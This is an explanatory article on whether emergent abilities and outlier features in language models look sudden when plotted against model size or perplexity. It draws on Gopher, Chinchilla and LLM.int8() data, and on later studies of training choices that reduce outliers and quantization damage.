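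Equal steps in model size are unequal steps in perplexity, whether size is plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis. Adding 10 billion parameters to the smallest model lowers its perplexity by 1.84, while going from 90 to 100 billion lowers it by only 0.02. Tenfold increases in size are equal steps on a logarithmic axis, but the first lowers perplexity by 1.79 and the second by 0.70. Equal steps in perplexity are also unequal steps in size. A model with a perplexity one point below the smallest model's has 2.7 billion parameters, and a model two points below has 16 billion.

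According to the formula, the perplexity of a model trained on 300 billion tokens can't fall below 7.02, and a third point would almost reach that limit. Every model above 100 billion parameters therefore falls between 7.55 and 7.02. The limit is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of 0.03 nats for the constant E, which is about 0.2 in perplexity here, and Lourie and colleagues found that estimates of E from small models vary wildly between samples of runs.

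Suppose a score climbs from chance to nearly perfect while a model doubles in size. If this happens between 1 and 2 billion parameters, the climb takes up 1% of the linear axis, 15% of the logarithmic axis and 30% of the perplexity axis, so it looks like a jump on the linear axis and a gentle slope on the perplexity axis. If it happens between 50 and 100 billion, the shares are 51%, 15% and 6%, so the climb looks most sudden on the perplexity axis.

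### The Gopher family

Real models show both effects. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes six models of very different sizes, each trained on 300 billion tokens. The largest is Gopher. The perplexities below are for WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. On the MMLU exam questions, random guessing gets about 25% of answers right.

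| Parameters | Perplexity | LAMBADA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 million | 41.54 | 30.1% | – |
| 117 million | 28.01 | 41.2% | – |
| 417 million | 19.48 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| 1.4 billion | 14.29 | 62.1% | 27.3% |
| 7.1 billion | 10.81 | 68.5% | 29.5% |
| 280 billion | 8.12 | 74.5% | 60.0% |

On a linear size axis, 86% of the improvement on LAMBADA happens in the first 2.5% of the graph, so the curve looks like a vertical leap followed by a long plateau. On a logarithmic axis, the gain slows steadily, from 26 points per tenfold increase in size at the small end to 4 at the large end. Against loss (the logarithm of the perplexity), the curve is close to a straight line, with gains of between 21 and 33 points per nat throughout. The linear size axis hid this simple trend by crowding the small models together. One would expect LAMBADA scores to follow the loss closely, because LAMBADA is itself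 a test of next-word prediction.

The exam scores behave quite differently. These are the average gains between neighbouring models, in percentage points:

| MMLU gain per | From 1.4 to 7.1 billion | From 7.1 to 280 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Billion parameters | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Tenfold increase in parameters | 3.1 | 19.1 |
| Point of perplexity | 0.63 | 11.3 |

Progress slowed to less than a third of its earlier rate by the first measure, but sped up sixfold by the second and eighteenfold by the third. Replacing size with perplexity therefore stretches out rises that happen among small models and sharpens those that happen among large ones. Most of the abilities that Wei and colleagues listed in 2022 are of the second kind, since they appeared only in the largest models of a family.

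### Models with different amounts of training

So far, every model in a comparison has had the same amount of training text, so larger always meant lower loss. When the amount of text varies, switching from size to perplexity can change the order of the models along the axis, which stretching the size axis cannot do.

If an ability appears once the loss drops below 2.10, then according to the formula, models trained on 300 billion tokens would gain it at 12 billion parameters, and models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens at 4.8 billion. Two laboratories, each training one of these families, would report different thresholds in both parameters and compute, with 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs for the first family and 4.0 × 10²² for the second. If they plotted the ability against loss, both families would lie on one curve and share one threshold.

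Chinchilla and Gopher, which used about the same compute, are the best-known real example. The smaller Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU to Gopher's 60.0%, and averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% on 62 BIG-bench tasks. On a parameter axis, the curve goes down from Chinchilla to Gopher. On a compute axis, the two models are at almost the same place but their MMLU scores differ by 7.6 points, so no curve that gives one score for each amount of compute can fit both. On a perplexity axis, the score rises as perplexity falls, because Chinchilla also has the lower perplexity.

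Chinchilla's perplexity on WikiText-103 is 7.16. Hoffmann and colleagues report 7.75 for Gopher, but Rae and colleagues report 8.12. In Rae and colleagues' table, 7.75 is Gopher's perplexity on a different collection, Curation Corpus, so Hoffmann and colleagues may have copied the wrong column. Chinchilla's perplexity is lower than either figure, but Hoffmann and colleagues warn that its training data, which is four times as large as Gopher's, is more likely to include some of the test articles. They therefore put more weight on the exams and BIG-bench.

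The scaling law alone would be weak evidence for this ranking, because it predicts a loss for Chinchilla only 1.3% lower than Gopher's. When Videau and colleagues fitted a law of this form to one grid of runs and used it to predict runs outside the fitted range, the average error was between 1.5% and 2.5%. The law treats the effects of model size and amount of text as separate, but they found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of the separate effects. Their own formula allows for this, and in it loss still always falls when either quantity grows, so the argument about stretching and crowding stays the same.

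Although Chinchilla had lower perplexity than Gopher, Gopher scored higher in four of the 57 exam subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics, and on four of the 62 BIG-bench tasks.

### What a change of axis can't remove

Within a family of models trained on the same amount of text, loss always falls smoothly as size increases, so each loss corresponds to exactly one size. Changing the horizontal axis from size to loss therefore can't remove a true discontinuity. Suppose the score is 30% for every size just below some N₀ and 60% for every size just above it. Models just smaller than N₀ have losses just above L(N₀), the loss at size N₀, and models just larger have losses just below it. So the score also jumps between 30% and 60% at L(N₀).

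A kink, a point where the slope changes abruptly, survives for a similar reason. By the chain rule, the slope against size on each side of the kink is the slope against loss on that side multiplied by dL/dN, which has a single nonzero value at the kink. If the curve against size is five times steeper just after the kink than just before it, the curve against loss is too. Flat stretches stay flat, although they may become longer or shorter. Dips also remain, and *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) notes that scores on some tasks fall over part of the range as models are scaled up.

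If a jump disappears when the same scores are replotted against perplexity, there are two possible explanations. One is that perplexity and size rank the models differently. For example, the exam scores of the 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher model, Chinchilla and the full-size Gopher, in order of size, are 29.5%, 67.6% and 60.0%, a steep rise followed by a fall. In order of perplexity, the scores rise steadily from 29.5% to 60.0% to 67.6%.

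The other explanation is that there were too few models to show the shape of the curve, as with the two largest PaLM models. Moving two distant points changes how steep the line between them looks, but doesn't show what happens between them. Gopher has 39 times as many parameters as the next largest model in its family. With fifty models in that gap, a real discontinuity would be visible on all three axes. The same caution applies to the outlier features that Dettmers and colleagues plotted against both size and perplexity.

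### The 2022 plot against perplexity

Wei and colleagues plotted exam scores against WikiText-103 perplexity for four Gopher models and four Chinchilla models. As in their plot against compute, the curves were flat near 25% and then rose steeply to the largest model in each family. They also divided the exam into humanities, social science, STEM and other subjects. The rise was largest in the humanities and social science and smallest in STEM, but on any given axis the four groups had similarly shaped curves.

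This is some evidence that the rise wasn't merely a result of plotting against compute, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the rise was sudden. Both families have a model with 7.1 billion parameters that scored close to chance, and the next one up is the largest, with 43 times the compute for Gopher and 66 times for Chinchilla. Each steep rise is therefore a line between two points. The plots should also look similar, because compute and perplexity ranked the models in nearly the same order.

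New designs might break this correlation. For example, models that look up passages in a database as they write could reach a low perplexity with fewer parameters and less compute. Wei and colleagues also warned that differences in training data make perplexity harder to compare between model families, and suggested treating emergence as a function of many correlated variables instead of looking for one correct axis.

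The choice of test text also matters, since a model's perplexity varies from text to text. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared losses on different datasets over hundreds of checkpoints and found that they are generally related by a shifted power law, meaning that after subtracting a constant from each loss, one is proportional to a power of the other. This is another smooth one-to-one change of axis, so switching from Wikipedia articles to web pages can stretch a curve but can't remove a jump from it.

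That holds only if the models share their training data. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* compares models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. The order of the two trend lines reverses when the perplexity on the horizontal axis is measured on program code instead of C4.

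## What did plotting internal features against perplexity show?

Dettmers and colleagues found outlier features while trying to fit large language models into less memory. Rounding a model's numbers to 8 bits did little harm in most small models but badly damaged large ones. They traced the damage to a few hidden dimensions with huge values. These dimensions seemed to spread to every layer suddenly, at about 6.7 billion parameters, when the researchers plotted the change against parameter count, but gradually when they plotted it against perplexity.

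### Why one huge value ruins 8-bit rounding

A model's numbers usually take up 16 bits each. Storing them in 8 bits halves the memory, but 8 bits allow only 256 different values, so the program has to round. A simple method, absmax quantization, scales a list of numbers so that the largest in absolute value becomes 127, then rounds each one to the nearest whole number:

q = round(127 × x / m)

Here x is the original number and m is the largest absolute value in the list. The program multiplies q by m/127 to recover an approximation of x, and m/127 is also the gap between neighbouring values that the program can represent.

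In an August 2022 blog post, Tim Dettmers, the paper's first author, gave an example with ten numbers, one of which is −67. The table shows how rounding affects the list with and without that number.

| Original | Rounded without −67 | Rounded with −67 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| −0.23 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.53 |
| −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
| −0.29 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
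| −2.11 | −2.11 | −2.11 |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| −67.00 | – | −67.00 |

Without the −67, the gap between representable values is 2.11/127, or about 0.017. With it, the gap is 67/127, or about 0.53, and every number within 0.26 of zero is rounded to zero. The average error of the nine ordinary numbers rises from 0.003 to 0.14. A model repeats such calculations across many layers, so the errors build up.

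With plain absmax rounding, perplexity rose modestly, from 14.43 to 15.11, for a model with 2.7 billion parameters. For a model with 13 billion, it rose from 12.45 to 19.08, which was worse than the 16.55 of the rounded model with 1.3 billion.

Giving each token's list its own scale doesn't solve the problem, because the huge values are in the same few positions of almost every list. LLM.int8(), the method from Dettmers and colleagues, therefore uses 16-bit multiplication for the positions that contain values of 6 or more and 8-bit multiplication for the rest, which hold over 99.9% of all values. This brought the 13-billion-parameter model back to a perplexity of 12.45.

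### What counts as an outlier feature

The researchers counted a hidden dimension as an outlier feature if it met three criteria:

- its values reach a magnitude of at least 6.0
- this happens in at least 25% of the model's layers
- it happens at no less than 6% of token positions

Values in other dimensions usually lie between −3.5 and 3.5. The researchers chose a cutoff of 6.0 because using 16-bit precision for all dimensions with values that large stopped perplexity from getting worse. They set the other two cutoffs so that their smallest model would have only one outlier feature.

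These cutoffs affect the shape of any graph. The share of layers can't be below 25% for any dimension that is counted. If magnitudes rose gradually but passed 6.0 in many layers at about the same model size, the share of layers would still jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo produced a similar effect by applying a cutoff to image models. Magnitudes below 6.0 could show whether this happened, but Dettmers and colleagues don't report them.

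The analysis covers ten models from three families: four GPT-2 models from OpenAI, five from Meta AI and GPT-J from the research group EleutherAI. Each family was trained with different software (Meta's is called Fairseq), so a software bug is unlikely to have produced the outliers. Each model has only one training run, so the analysis can't measure how much the results would vary with the seed.

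Outlier features are easy to confuse with what *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) calls massive activations. A massive activation is a single extreme value at very few tokens, whereas an outlier feature is a dimension with large values at many tokens. In two LLaMA2 models, no outlier feature shared a dimension with a massive activation.

### Deleting the outlier dimensions

To test whether the outlier dimensions matter, Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero. Perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, which would take a model from a perplexity of 13.3 to between about 93 and 146. As a control, they set seven randomly chosen dimensions to zero instead, and perplexity rose by only 0.1%.

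They also measured the effect on attention. An attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it draws on. Deleting the outliers cut the largest single weight from about 40% to about 20% on average, while deleting random dimensions lowered it by 0.3% at most.

By this measure, the outliers were already important in small models. In the smallest GPT-2 model, which has a single outlier dimension, deleting that dimension cut the largest attention weight from 45% to 19%. In the Fairseq model with 6.7 billion parameters, deleting the outliers cut it from 35% to 13%. The biggest drop, from 55% to 10%, was in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and is therefore below the size of the supposed shift. The reported change at 6.7 billion parameters is in how widely the outliers spread, and their effect on attention does not jump with it.

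Dettmers suggests that models use these dimensions to switch off other features. If a dimension holds about −60 for every token, a layer can give it a positive weight when calculating some output. That makes the output very negative, and the next step can turn it into zero. This is easier if the large value is always in the same dimension. In his account, the dimension varies between layers and between batches of text in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. About 60% of layers use the same dimension in models with 2.7 to 6 billion parameters, and all layers do at 6.7 billion. He presents this explanation as more speculative than the paper's claims.

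*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) instead proposes that outliers rescale other values. Transformers contain normalisation steps that adjust a list of numbers together, so one huge value can shrink all the others. The paper also found that removing outliers harms a model unless its designers add another way to rescale. Both explanations fit the deletion results, but neither implies that outliers have to reach every layer at a particular model size.

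### Ten models on two axes

The table shows the main results for all ten models, in order of perplexity on C4. The last column gives the median value of each model's most common outlier.

| Model | Perplexity | Parameters | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Token positions affected | Median value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33.5 | 117 million | 1 | 25% | 6% | −7 |
| GPT-2 | 26.0 | 345 million | 2 | 29% | 18% | 7 |
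| Fairseq | 25.7 | 125 million | 2 | 25% | 22% | −23 |
| GPT-2 | 22.6 | 762 million | 2 | 31% | 16% | −6 |
| GPT-2 | 21.0 | 1.5 billion | 2 | 41% | 35% | −9 |
| Fairseq | 15.9 | 1.3 billion | 4 | 64% | 47% | −21 |
| Fairseq | 14.4 | 2.7 billion | 5 | 52% | 18% | −16 |
| GPT-J | 13.8 | 6.0 billion | 6 | 62% | 28% | −17 |
| Fairseq | 13.3 | 6.7 billion | 6 | 100% | 75% | −40 |
| Fairseq | 12.5 | 13 billion | 7 | 100% | 73% | −58 |

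Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers affected rises from 62% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 28% to 75%. (The paper's text gives the starting values as 65% and 35%.) Dettmers and colleagues call this a sudden shift when they measure scale by parameters.

LLM.int8() reports that outlier features spread smoothly when plotted against perplexity rather than model size, increasing exponentially as perplexity falls, and concludes that there is "nothing sudden about emergence". If so, researchers might be able to detect such features in small models before the shift. The paper also argues that when the shift happens depends on perplexity, not size alone, since perplexity is also affected by the amount and quality of the training data.

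However, the paper doesn't report a fitted exponential. The lines in its plots are spline interpolations, with four segments in the plot against size and nine in the plot against perplexity, so part of the visual difference may come from the interpolation. The points don't follow a very smooth curve in either plot. As perplexity falls from 15.9 to 14.4, the share of layers drops from 64% to 52%, and the share of token positions drops from 47% to 18%.

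The size of the outliers also follows a different pattern from the other measures. In the Fairseq family, the median of the most common outlier shrinks from 23 to 16 in absolute value between 125 million and 2.7 billion parameters, then grows to 40 at 6.7 billion and 58 at 13 billion. This growth helps explain why rounding does so much more damage at 13 billion parameters. The outliers already affect every layer at 6.7 billion, but plain absmax rounding adds only 1.3 points of perplexity at that size, compared with 6.6 at 13 billion.

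### Could the smaller models have predicted the shift?

If the spread of outliers follows a smooth exponential in perplexity, a curve fitted to the eight models before the shift should roughly predict the result for the ninth. Dettmers and colleagues didn't run this test, so the fits below are a new calculation from the rounded values in their table. Each fit is an ordinary least-squares line through the natural logarithms of the results.

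For the share of layers, in per cent, the exponential fit against perplexity P is

layers ≈ 120.8 × e^(−0.053 × P)

and the power-law fit against size N, in billions of parameters, is

layers ≈ 41.0 × N^0.249

The same method applied to the other two measures gives these predictions:

| Measure | Predicted from perplexity | Predicted from size | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers affected, 6.7 billion | 60% | 66% | 100% |
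| Layers affected, 13 billion | 62% | 78% | 100% |
| Token positions affected, 6.7 billion | 36% | 36% | 75% |
| Outlier dimensions, 6.7 billion | 5.2 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Outlier dimensions, 13 billion | 5.6 | 7.2 | 7 |

Neither perplexity nor parameter count predicts the shift. From GPT-J to the next model, the perplexity fit rises by less than 2 percentage points, whereas the actual share of layers rose by 38. If extended, the perplexity fit would reach 100% at a perplexity of about 3.6, and the size fit would reach it at about 36 billion parameters.

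Other simple curves also fall short of 100% of layers at 6.7 billion parameters. A straight line against perplexity predicts 59%, and exponential curves that rise from a floor of 20% or 24%, instead of from zero, predict 63% and 70%. A forecaster could always pick a formula that bends sharply enough to reach 100%, but the first eight models would have given no reason to choose it.

The predictions are also very uncertain, because eight models is a small sample. If the errors in the logarithms are normally distributed, the 95% prediction interval for the next model runs from 37% to 96% for the perplexity fit and from 38% to 115% for the size fit, whose formula doesn't cap the share at 100%. The actual result is just outside the first interval and inside the second, so the size fit doesn't rule out the shift, but only because its interval is so wide. Perplexity also fits the eight models only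 slightly better than size does, explaining 84% of the variation in the logarithm of the share, compared with 81%.

The number of outlier dimensions is easier to extrapolate, and this is the best evidence for a gradual trend. The fits against size and perplexity both come within one of the correct number at 6.7 billion parameters. This is an easy test, though, because GPT-J already had six outlier dimensions, and assuming no change would have given the exact number. At 13 billion parameters, where the number did change, the prediction from size was closer than the one from perplexity.

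### How much of each axis the shift takes up

The spacing of the models along each axis can't explain why the shift looked sudden against size and gradual against perplexity. The step from GPT-J to the 6.7-billion-parameter model covers 2.4% of the perplexity range, which runs from 33.5 to 12.5, and 2.3% of the size range on a logarithmic axis. On a linear size axis it covers 5.4%, more than on the perplexity axis.

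From the smallest model to GPT-J, the share of layers rose by an average of about 1.9 percentage points per point of perplexity. In the step after GPT-J, it rose by 76 per point, about 40 times as steeply. On a logarithmic size axis, the step is about 37 times as steep as the earlier average, so the shift is about as abrupt on either axis.

The step from 62% to 100% also crosses from one model family to another. According to EleutherAI's documentation page, *GPT-J 6B*, the model's developers trained it on 402 billion tokens of the Pile, a mixed collection of text, and it encodes token positions with rotary position embedding. The Fairseq models learned from a different mixture of books, Wikipedia, news and web pages. Differences in training data, design or size could therefore have contributed to the jump. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (Ahmadian et al., 2023) found that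 outlier dimensions depend on training conditions and are not an inherent product of scale.

Without GPT-J, the shift is much harder to locate. In the Fairseq family, the share of layers is 52% at 2.7 billion parameters and 100% at 6.7 billion, with no model in between, so it is unclear whether the rise is sudden or gradual. This interval covers 20% of the family's range on a logarithmic size axis but only 9% of its perplexity range, so plotting against perplexity makes the shift look more sudden within this family.

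Fitting only the three smaller Fairseq models doesn't give an accurate forecast either. For the model with 6.7 billion parameters, the fit to perplexity predicts that 66% of layers will be affected, and the fit to size predicts 80%. Both predictions are uncertain because they are based on only three points, but the actual share was higher than either.

### Does perplexity order the models better than size?

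Dettmers and colleagues give a second reason for preferring perplexity. They report that the number of outlier features rises in a "strictly monotonic" way as perplexity falls, but not as size increases. In their table, the number never decreases as perplexity improves, but it doesn't rise with every improvement, as "strictly monotonic" would require. Four models with perplexities from 26.0 to 21.0 all have two outlier features, and both GPT-J and the 6.7-billion-parameter model have six.

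Listed by increasing model size, the numbers of outlier dimensions are 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 2, 5, 6, 6 and 7. The number falls only once, from four in the Fairseq model with 1.3 billion parameters to two in the GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion. Perplexity puts these two models in the right order, since the GPT-2 model has the higher perplexity (21.0, against 15.9 for the Fairseq model). This pair is the only evidence that perplexity orders the models better than size does.

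The pair isn't a clean comparison because the two models come from different laboratories and have different training data. The Fairseq data include two collections drawn from Common Crawl, the web archive that C4 also comes from, which may explain some of the gap in C4 perplexity. Within each family, the two measures rank the models in the same order, so neither can do better than the other.

The share of layers affected tracks model size slightly more closely than it tracks perplexity. The share falls once when the models are ordered by size, from 64% to 41% between the same two models, and twice when they are ordered by perplexity, from 29% to 25% and from 64% to 52%.

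Another pair of models gives more support to the idea that perplexity determines how far outliers spread. The GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters and the Fairseq model with only 125 million have almost the same perplexity, 26.0 and 25.7. Both have two outlier dimensions, which affect 29% of layers and 18% of token positions in the GPT-2 model, and 25% and 22% in the Fairseq model. But the outliers differ in magnitude, as the most common one has a median value of 7 in the GPT-2 model and −23 in the Fairseq model.

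### Dettmers's proposal for forecasting

In the blog post, Dettmers warned other researchers not to generalise from transformers below 6.7 billion parameters to those above, because he considered them two different types. He wrote that after the shift, attention concentrates on very few tokens, and researchers can remove well below 5% of the feed-forward weights in each layer without serious damage, compared with about 30% before it. He listed both among the findings that were too hard to verify robustly for the paper.

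The warning was a problem for researchers with limited computing power. Dettmers's own standard test model at Facebook AI Research had 1.3 billion parameters, and he found the work slow even with 384 processors. His other conclusion was that such researchers could train several small models, for example with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and measure an emergent property in each. They could then see how a new method's results change as that property grows, and use the trend to judge whether the method would still work beyond the shift.

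Dettmers hoped that this would lead to "scaling laws of emergence". If some internal statistic rises with a model's abilities and follows a curve that will eventually cross a threshold, researchers might be able to use it to predict a new emergent property. Properties that appear only above 175 billion parameters might then already be measurable in Meta's openly available OPT models.

The 2022 table has models close to the three sizes he suggested, with 125 million, 345 million and 1.3 billion parameters. In another new calculation, an exponential fit against perplexity for these three models predicts that outliers will affect 73% of layers at 2.7 billion parameters, 77% at 6 billion and 80% at 6.7 billion. The actual shares are 52%, 62% and 100%, so the proposed method would have overestimated the share at 2.7 and 6 billion parameters and underestimated it at 6.7 billion.

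Dettmers and colleagues knew that outliers in every layer mattered because they had already seen 8-bit rounding fail in large models. A researcher trying to forecast an unknown property would have to decide which statistic to follow, and at what value the model's behavior would change, without having seen such a change.

Later measurements on other models make a general law look less likely. Using nearly the same definition of an outlier feature, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. Fairseq models of similar size have 6 and 7, so the number grows much more with size in LLaMA2 than in Fairseq.

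An informal rerun found no shift. *outlier features*, a post on arb8020's personal blog, applied the three cutoffs to five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Outliers affected between 30% and 35% of layers in every model, so the plot was flat against both size and perplexity, which ranged from 22.28 down to 8.97. This is weak evidence, because the procedure evidently counted something different from the 2022 study. It found between 777 and 16,563 outliers per model and averaged the share of layers over all of them. It also measured perplexity on different text.

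*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to forecast large internal values, specifically massive activations. The researchers studied nine models of the Pythia family, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They divided the largest value in a layer by the median value, which avoids a fixed cutoff. The highest ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 at 1.4 billion parameters and 3,200 at 12 billion. It rose steeply up to 1 billion parameters, levelled off and then rose again beyond 6 billion. The researchers describe this as gradual emergence with scale.

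They also tried to predict how the ratio develops during training from a model's design, such as its number of layers and attention heads. A formula with five constants closely fitted the training curves of 188 layers. They then predicted those constants for a fifth of the layers, which they had kept out of the fitting. The ratio's long-run level was fairly predictable, with a best score of 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The constant that mainly controls when the ratio peaks was almost unpredictable, with a best score of 0.06. Because the test held out individual layers rather than whole models, it didn't show that small models can predict a larger one.

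The 2022 data support a gradual build-up. Before the shift, the number of outlier dimensions rose from one to six, and the share of layers they affected rose from 25% to about 60%. Researchers could see both trends in models far smaller than 6.7 billion parameters. But the trends did not indicate that the next model would have outliers in every layer, whether scale was measured by size or by perplexity. A proper test would need several models from one family between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, and a formula chosen before anyone measured the larger ones.

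## Are outlier features a result of scale or of training choices?

The ten models that Dettmers and colleagues compared differed in training as well as size. Later researchers varied the training but kept the size fixed, and found that models can have large outliers or almost none, even when their perplexities are equal.

### One training choice at a time

Ahmadian et al. started from a puzzle about two very large models. Rounding to 8 bits badly damages Meta's OPT-175B, but does little harm to BLOOM-176B, which is about the same size. To find out why, they trained a transformer with 6 billion parameters many times from scratch, for up to 75,000 steps each time, and varied four choices:

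- weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step
- gradient clipping, which scales down unusually large updates
- dropout, which sets a random share of values to zero during training
- the 16-bit number format, either fp16 or bf16, which is less precise but covers a much wider range of magnitudes

The table shows average scores on eight tests.

| Training choice | Before rounding | After 8-bit rounding |
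|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1, no clipping | 65.99 | 65.90 |
| Weight decay 0.001, no clipping | 66.21 | 65.38 |
| Weight decay 0.001, with clipping | 65.37 | 65.65 |
| bf16, weight decay 0.01 | 65.42 | 65.90 |
| fp16, weight decay 0.01 | 64.91 | 63.87 |
| No dropout | 65.93 | 66.11 |
| Dropout of 40% | 64.17 | 63.98 |

Weak weight decay and fp16 made the model more fragile, and clipping seemed to make up for weak weight decay. But the differences are small, and the paper gives one result per setting. Some models scored up to 0.48 points higher after rounding, which is probably noise, so only the drops of 0.83 and 1.04 points stand out. Measurements inside the network are clearer. In one attention layer, the rounding error was 6.9 times as large with fp16 as with bf16. This fits the original puzzle, since BLOOM's developers used bf16 and OPT's used fp16.

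Ahmadian et al. then combined the best settings (weight decay of 0.1, clipping, no dropout and bf16) and trained models with up to 52 billion parameters. Rounding to 8 bits barely changed the largest model's performance. The paper's introduction reports a drop of 0.24% in one place and 0.26% in another, while its detailed results show a slight gain, from 77.31 to 77.39. By contrast, rounding reduced OPT-66B's performance by about 42% on three of the same tests. So a model well above 6.7 billion parameters isn't necessarily hard to round.

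### No outliers, or none above 6.0?

By the original criteria, neither the 6-billion-parameter variants nor the fully trained models had any outlier dimensions, whereas GPT-J, which also has 6 billion parameters, has six.

The result depends partly on the cutoff of 6.0, which has no fixed meaning across models. Halving every value in a list and doubling the weights that the next step applies to it would leave the model's output unchanged, but a value of 10 would become 5 and fall below the cutoff. Ahmadian et al. therefore lowered the cutoff to 4.2, the level at which their smallest model had a single outlier dimension. The 6-billion-parameter model trained with fp16 and a weight decay of 0.01 now had six, which affected 66% of layers and 68% of token positions. All the other variants of that size still had none. Changing the training was enough to take a model from no outliers to a pattern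 much like GPT-J's, at least under the lower cutoff.

The researchers also used a relative cutoff, counting values more than four standard deviations above a token's average. By this definition their models do have outliers: the fully trained model with 6 billion parameters had seven outlier dimensions, and the one with 410 million had 55. They found no clear link between any of these counts and the damage from rounding. They did show that large models can tolerate simple 8-bit rounding, and that result doesn't depend on how outliers are defined.

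### Equal perplexity, different outliers

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, avoided cutoffs altogether. They calculated s, the root mean square of each hidden dimension's values over all tokens, and then

kurtosis = (mean of s⁴) / (mean of s²)²

where both means are over dimensions. The kurtosis is 1 if all dimensions are equally large, and equals the number of dimensions if a single one dominates completely. In a model with 768 dimensions, for example, one dimension 20 times as large as the rest gives a kurtosis of about 91.

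The researchers redesigned the transformer by removing its normalisation steps and adding other ways to keep training stable. At 1.2 billion parameters, the standard and redesigned models both reached a perplexity of 13.9, but kurtosis was up to 10,000 times lower in some layers of the redesigned model at some points in training. At 7 billion parameters, just above the supposed threshold, the standard model's kurtosis passed 600, while the redesigned model's never reached 10, at about the same loss. The larger models were trained on only 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter (Chinchilla was trained on 20 per parameter), so the results don't show what would have happened later in training. However, the standard model had already developed extreme outliers within those 6 billion tokens.

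He and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates. The usual choice, Adam, gives every parameter its own step size, which favours the coordinates in which the model stores its numbers. SOAP, an alternative, applies the same rule in rotated coordinates, each of which mixes many of the original ones. The table shows some of their results for models with 125 million parameters.

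| Design and training | Kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity after 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with dropout | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Standard, no dropout | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 |
| Redesigned, with dropout | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| Standard, with SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Redesigned, with SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

The second and third models have nearly the same perplexity, 15.53 and 15.64, so perplexity could not have predicted that rounding would ruin one and hardly affect the other. The damage also appears in models about fifty times smaller than the 6.7-billion-parameter threshold. This doesn't directly contradict the 2022 results, because the rounding method was different and its effect on the standard models varied a lot between trials.

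The two sets of experiments disagree about dropout. Removing it increased kurtosis in the standard model here, whereas more dropout was associated with slightly more damage in the 6-billion-parameter models. Both effects are noisy, but the effect of one training choice could also plausibly depend on the others.

### A trillion tokens without outliers

Outliers might just take longer to appear under a different training recipe, so long training runs are a better test. The longest run is in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, or over 700 per parameter. They replaced Adam with Muon, an optimiser that updates each table of parameters as a whole, for everything except the token tables. They also gave each normalisation step a single scale instead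 of one per dimension, and added a step that spreads out large values from the token tables.

In shorter runs of 100 billion tokens, they measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for values that follow a bell curve and isn't comparable to He and colleagues' kurtosis. It was 1,819 with Adam and 0.04 with all three changes, with perplexities of 11.4 and 11.2 respectively. Muon alone only reduced excess kurtosis to 1,575, and Muon plus one of the other changes reduced it to 67 or 703, depending on the change. In the full run, outliers still hadn't appeared after a trillion tokens. Rounded to 4 bits, the finished model averaged 35.7 on ten tests, while a model trained with Adam on as much text averaged 26.5, with several scores close to chance.

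Attention in the outlier-free model still concentrated heavily on the first few tokens. Researchers had often blamed this pattern, called an attention sink, for outliers, but the model evidently produced it without extreme values. Park and colleagues showed that long training doesn't have to produce outliers. They didn't train anything above 1.4 billion parameters, though, so their work doesn't show that the method would work at every size.

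*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison at equal loss, using the same model trained with six optimisers. At 760 million parameters, that loss was 2.75 nats, a perplexity of 15.6. After 4-bit rounding, average accuracy on three tests ranged from 46% with SOAP to 59% with both AdamW (a version of Adam) and Shampoo (another optimiser that works on whole tables of weights).

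Neither a low outlier score nor equal loss guarantees that a model will perform well after rounding. In the experiments by Vlassis and colleagues, Shampoo produced the largest outliers, relative to the median value, but the least damage in most of the larger models. Muon produced the smallest outliers, yet at 1.5 billion parameters its model scored 48% after rounding, against 63% for AdamW. The paper's explanation is that outlier measures describe single layers, whereas rounding errors grow or shrink as they pass through the network. Muon and SOAP did much better in the other two studies, which used different designs and, in SOAP's case, 8 bits.

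### Massive activations

Much of the newer research studies massive activations rather than outlier features. Massive activations occur at very few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* loosely defines one as a value that is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, a layer produces roughly 40,000 values for a short text, and at most four of them qualify. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The massive activations occur at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

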